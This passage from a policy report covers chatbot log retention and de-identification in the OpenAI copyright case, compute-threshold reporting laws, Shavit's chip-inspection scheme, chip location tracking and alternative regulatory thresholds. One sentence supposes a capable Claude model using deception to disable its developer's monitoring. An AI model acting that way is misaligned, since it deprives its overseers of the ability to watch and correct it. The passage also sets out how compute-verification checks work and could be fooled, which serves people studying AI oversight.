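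| Remedy | What the hospital does | What the lawyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Deletes the text after 30 days | The whole chat, since the lawsuit began in the fourth month |
| Separating identity from content | Replaces her name with a code and stores the key elsewhere | The chance to interview her or check her diagnosis, unless a court opens the key |
| Encryption with controlled access | Keeps the full text, but lets only approved people decrypt it | Time, and the freedom to search without the hospital's help |
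| Summaries | Keeps monthly counts of symptoms and urgency ranks | Her exact words, and any pattern that nobody thought to count |
| Zero retention | Buys a service whose supplier stores no chats | The supplier's copy, and all the text if the hospital keeps none either |

Short retention is the simplest protection, because nobody can steal or demand a chat that no longer exists. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticizes OpenAI on this point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much. But a US company must suspend routine deletion of relevant records once it is sued, so a company with a 30-day policy can't guarantee customers that their chats will be deleted in 30 days. If the hospital's log is hash-linked, the hash that remains after deletion would at least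 show the lawyer that an entry had existed.

Controlled access made the publishers depend on equipment run by OpenAI, their opponent, when they inspected its training data. They had to work on OpenAI's laptops in one room in San Francisco, and they reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI's engineers later erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says that the Times had asked for the change that caused this, that the change affected only a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost.

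Summaries contain less private detail than transcripts, and Anthropic's Clio shows that a company can learn a lot from groups of conversations. A regulator could use summaries to find out how often pregnant patients report headaches, but a lawyer who has to prove what the chatbot told one patient needs the transcript.

Zero-retention contracts protect privacy the most, but they also hinder investigators the most. Wang's order could not preserve chats that OpenAI had never stored. Only business customers can get these contracts, so a person asking ChatGPT about an illness could not use one to keep the chat out of the case. OpenAI has previewed a system to detect misuse in zero-retention traffic without showing the content to its staff, but investigators would still have no conversations to read. A business customer can solve part of the problem by keeping its own log, but then the evidence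 is held by the organisation whose conduct may be in dispute.

### Why removing names may not be enough

OpenAI says it ran the 20 million chats through a procedure that removes personal identifiers and other sensitive details, such as passwords. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thorough or effective the procedure was.

Software can easily find names and phone numbers because they have recognisable forms, but the vet in the example is harder to protect. Even without her name, the chat describes a pregnant woman who is the only vet in a village, so her neighbours would recognise her immediately. If the software also removes her job and the village, a reader may still identify her by combining this chat with others from the same account. Removing the pregnancy as well would make the chat useless to the lawyer, whose case is about pregnant patients.

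In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of more than 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from the places, surnames and ailments she had looked up. Chats usually contain more context than searches, and a language model with web access could try to identify users from thousands of chats in the same way.

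If about one chat in ten contained private information, as in Anthropic's test of Clio, then about 2 million of the 20 million did. Even software that removed all the private details from 99 per cent of those would still leave some in 20,000 chats. The users who wrote them would then depend on the protective order and OpenAI's access controls. OpenAI says these controls should prevent the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant to the case.

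## Reporting and checking large training runs

The publishers could demand OpenAI's chat logs because ChatGPT was already on the market. A model still in training has no users, and outsiders may not know it exists. Governments have therefore tried to make developers report their largest training runs, and researchers have worked out how inspectors might check the reports. The US federal government required these reports for less than 15 months.

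### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The company had to describe the training, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

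The order also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

The Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024 to put parts of the order on a permanent footing.

| Measure | What it required | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The order's own reporting duty | Reports on models and clusters above the thresholds | Ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order |
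| Proposed rule of January 2024 | Cloud companies would verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks | Still a proposal at the revocation. It also relied on a 2021 order from Trump's first term, which the revocation left in place |
| Proposed rule of September 2024 | Companies would notify the department every quarter if they had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months, and then answer its questions | Still a proposal at the revocation, which removed the order it was meant to carry out |

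The two proposals would have worked best together. A developer that rented its chips and didn't report its training run would still have appeared in the cloud company's records. But the identity checks would have applied only to foreign customers of American cloud companies and their resellers, so they would have missed an American developer, or a foreign one with its own chips.

The Commerce Department had no way to check what companies told it in their quarterly reports. That is a stronger criticism of the reports than the Trump administration's complaint that Biden's AI policies were barriers to innovation. The complaint is weak here because the department expected the reports to affect no more than 15 companies, all of which would have known their plans months ahead.

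### Thresholds in California, New York and the EU

Training compute is still the main test of which models count as "frontier".

| Law | Threshold | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports and, for large companies, a published safety framework and summaries of internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties |
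| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the provider can contest, and a duty to notify the European Commission within two weeks |

Illinois has a frontier AI law too, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

The EU's rule is the closest to Biden's order, because its two-week deadline starts when the provider meets the threshold or learns that it will. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but not to announce a training run, so the state might learn about an unreleased model only from the company's summaries of internal risks.

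A federal law could change the thresholds in either direction. The confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would set the threshold at 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes another draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on model development for three years. Nobody had introduced that draft by early December.

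### Estimating the operations

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion (4 × 10¹¹) parameters trained on 40 trillion (4 × 10¹³) tokens, the formula gives 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just under the threshold in California and New York and almost ten times the EU's.

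The training time depends on the number and speed of the chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. They would need 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 139 days, to finish the run.

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model is rewarded for good results) as well as the original run. Another 4 × 10²⁴ operations in these later stages, about 4 per cent more, would take this model to the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. An outsider who knew only such a model's full size could overestimate the total several times over.

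A cloud company could make its own rough estimate from the number of chips and the rental time. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second may have a maximum speed of 10¹⁵, so the company could tell only that its customer performed at most 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. It couldn't tell whether the run crossed 10²⁶, but it would have enough reason to ask the developer.

### Shavit's plan for inspections

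To check the developer's answer, an inspector needs evidence from the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposes a system for collecting it. Shavit compares the system with the inspection of nuclear plants, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or bombs. The same chips can likewise train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and nobody can tell which from outside the building.

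The plan has six steps:

1. Governments track each specialised AI chip from the factory to its buyer and keep a directory of owners.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses its work and copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it as a fingerprint.
3. The developer keeps a training record, which contains the training data in order, the settings and copies of the whole model from different stages. Inspectors receive hashes of this record, so the developer can't rewrite it later.
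4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
5. For every fingerprint, the developer must supply a training record that leads to those weights.
6. Inspectors test the record and then use it to check the rules, such as a limit on training compute.

The moments in step 2 must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. The weights make a good fingerprint because they depend on everything that happened earlier in training, and a model has so many of them that a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same values by chance.

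Repeating the whole run in step 6 would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would instead pick a few pairs of neighbouring copies. For each pair, they would start from the earlier copy, repeat the training between the two, and check whether the result matches the later copy. The match can only be approximate, because small variations in the hardware cause even identical runs to diverge.

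Developers would not want to hand over their data and weights to have a training run checked. Shavit suggests running the test on separate computers that both sides trust and that have no connection to the outside world. Inspectors would learn whether the training record passed and whether the run obeyed the rules, without seeing the data or weights.

A developer hiding a training run couldn't explain the fingerprints on its chips without providing a training record. If it provided a false one, it would have to invent a training history that ended in the same weights.

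### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one unexplained fingerprint is enough to expose a hidden run. If a share *q* of the chips holds evidence and inspectors sample *n* at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose 1 per cent of chips hold evidence of a training run. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would be 1 per cent of a stock of two million. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, each has a 99 per cent chance of holding no evidence, and the chance that none of the 300 holds any is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the run.

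The required sample size depends much more on the share of chips that hold evidence than on the total number of chips. If only one chip in a thousand held evidence, a sample of 300 would find it 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Shavit also includes time in this calculation, since a chip used in a run may not have saved a fingerprint. He assumes that each chip saves one every ten days on average, which gives it about a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one within 30 days. The next table shows how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

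| Size of the run | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to catch because they need so many chips. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, if each could check 1,000 chips a year. That is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time.

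With this formula, Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from the first 10²⁶ operations doesn't prove that a run went further. Inspectors could compensate by targeting half the legal limit and taking more samples.

### The missing parts

Shavit presents the plan as a set of problems to solve, the hardest of which is testing whether a training record is genuine. Earlier researchers designed such tests to settle who owned a model, and others then found ways to fool the tests. Inspectors would have a harder task than settling ownership, because a dishonest developer knows the true training history and might spend more on forging a record than it spent on the training run.

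Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, so they couldn't tailor a false record to fingerprints that don't exist yet. Committing in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, where a model produces some of its training data during training. This is a bigger problem than it was in 2023, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems.

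By 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that lacked the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. Chips used for AI training also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish the two kinds of work. Some chips would need an exemption, and the inspectors' findings would then apply only to the rest.

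In a 2025 study, Mauricio Baker and colleagues added options that depend less on the chip, including separate monitoring devices attached to the chips and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. External devices could help with chips already in use. But some of this technology also had not been built or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

Companies could admit outside inspectors without any new hardware. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how Anthropic divides its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. Such inspections could start long before Shavit's system, and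 experienced people might notice things that a fingerprint can't show. But they offer much less protection than that system against a company that hides a project, and the company can end the inspectors' access.

### Finding out where the chips are

Chip tracking is the part of Shavit's plan closest to becoming law. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know whether chips sold elsewhere end up there. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

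Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, as drafted, allows three methods: inspections of the building, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip.

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing a signal to the chip and back. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 750 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds.

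A slow reply proves nothing by itself, because a congested network also causes delays. A fast reply could be misleading if a smuggler had extracted the chip's key and put it in another computer in Singapore. The method also doesn't show what the chip is computing. It would support the directory in Shavit's first step, but not the inspections that follow.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but other evidence supports his account. Reuters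 reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

Nvidia argued publicly in 2025 that hidden controls in chips would help hackers, and foreign customers may avoid chips that report to the US government. The security argument is strongest against a switch that could disable a chip remotely, which is not one of the act's three methods. But even a location signal needs secure keys and software, and a flaw in either would affect every chip that used them.

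Privacy advocates worry that regular signals would show where a customer's machines are and when they are running, and that governments could later extend the location system to monitor the work itself. A rough location reveals little about a data centre with thousands of chips, but the risk is greater for individuals. Shavit excludes personal computers from his plan because policing them would require unacceptable surveillance. Asking only which country a chip is in, and deleting the replies after checking them, would reduce the intrusion.

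By 9 December 2026, the House of Representatives had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which made the act likely to become law, though it hadn't yet. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful effort, supported by the White House, to remove a different export measure from the defence bill.

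### Frontier models under the threshold

Even perfect checks of training compute would be of limited use if the most capable models didn't need much of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, who has access to the real figures as Anthropic's chief science officer, added that outside estimates had usually been too high.

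*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on X that the totals include reinforcement learning, so its omission doesn't explain why they are low.

Under SB 53, only a model above the threshold is a "frontier model", and the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on that term. If a Claude model below the threshold used deception to disable Anthropic's monitoring, the company might have no duty to report it, however capable the model was. Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" if any of its other models had crossed the threshold. Kaplan's use of the word "most" is consistent with that, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that the company's largest models have crossed it.

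The finding also affects the argument over the lower threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that this threshold would impose costs on small developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models use around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, show that a threshold anywhere near 10²⁷ would miss most of one leading company's models. Sacks may still be right that many start-ups will pass 10²⁵ as chips get cheaper.

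Smaller training runs are harder for inspectors to find. If a developer could train a frontier model with 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, it would need a tenth of the chips for the same length of time, and inspectors would have to sample about ten times as many chips to find the run. backslashN calls this bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them, but clusters below the monitored size may now be large enough to do so.

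How soon this becomes a serious problem depends on how quickly training methods improve. Nesov gives an example using his own guesses: if one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could match it with 10²⁶. A fixed threshold therefore covers a smaller share of dangerous models each year, even if no company tries to avoid it.

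### Capability, spending and company size

The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. For example, a law could apply to any model that can find and exploit software flaws without help, regardless of the size of its training run. But officials would need reliable tests, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in 2025 that such tests were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is particularly difficult. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) points out that companies partly justify releasing models with evidence that they lack such abilities, but that models now do so well on existing tests that the results no longer show the limits of what they can do. Capability tests also can't give officials advance notice of a training run, because a model has to exist before anyone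 can test it.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers can follow during training. It shows how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Loss falls whether a developer uses more computing power or better methods, so it would reflect improvements that a compute threshold misses. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits and not cross each one until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he considers loss an incomplete basis for a limit because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A regulator would also have to test every company's models on the same text to compare them.

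Spending is easier to audit. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $133 million. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. This run would have been covered if the bill had required either condition instead of both, because it exceeds the cost threshold but is 4 per cent below the operations threshold.

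Some newer proposals count a company's whole research budget. California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for AI research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the bill covers companies that spent more than $1 billion, including salaries, on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. A budget test is harder to evade by splitting a project into smaller runs. But it would miss a company that copied a leader's methods cheaply, and officials would have to decide which salaries and experiments count as frontier research.

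Company size, which SB 53 measures by revenue, is the simplest test to apply because companies already keep accounts. It also protects small businesses from rules they can't afford to follow. But a new company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything, so a revenue test can miss dangerous developers.

Compute has two advantages over these tests. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against chips, buildings and cloud bills. A compute threshold also spares the great majority of developers, who use far less than 10²⁵ operations. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These are good reasons to use it as a first filter. The threshold should be low enough to include models like Anthropic's, and crossing it should automatically require only a short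 notice. Regulators could then use capability tests to decide which models need stricter rules. The EU's law already works partly this way, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk based on its abilities or its number of users.

A first filter also needs regular adjustment. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Instead, the state's technology department conducts a yearly review and sends recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which sets out the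 task, says the definition should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier". California's threshold will stay at 10²⁶ until the legislature acts on a recommendation.
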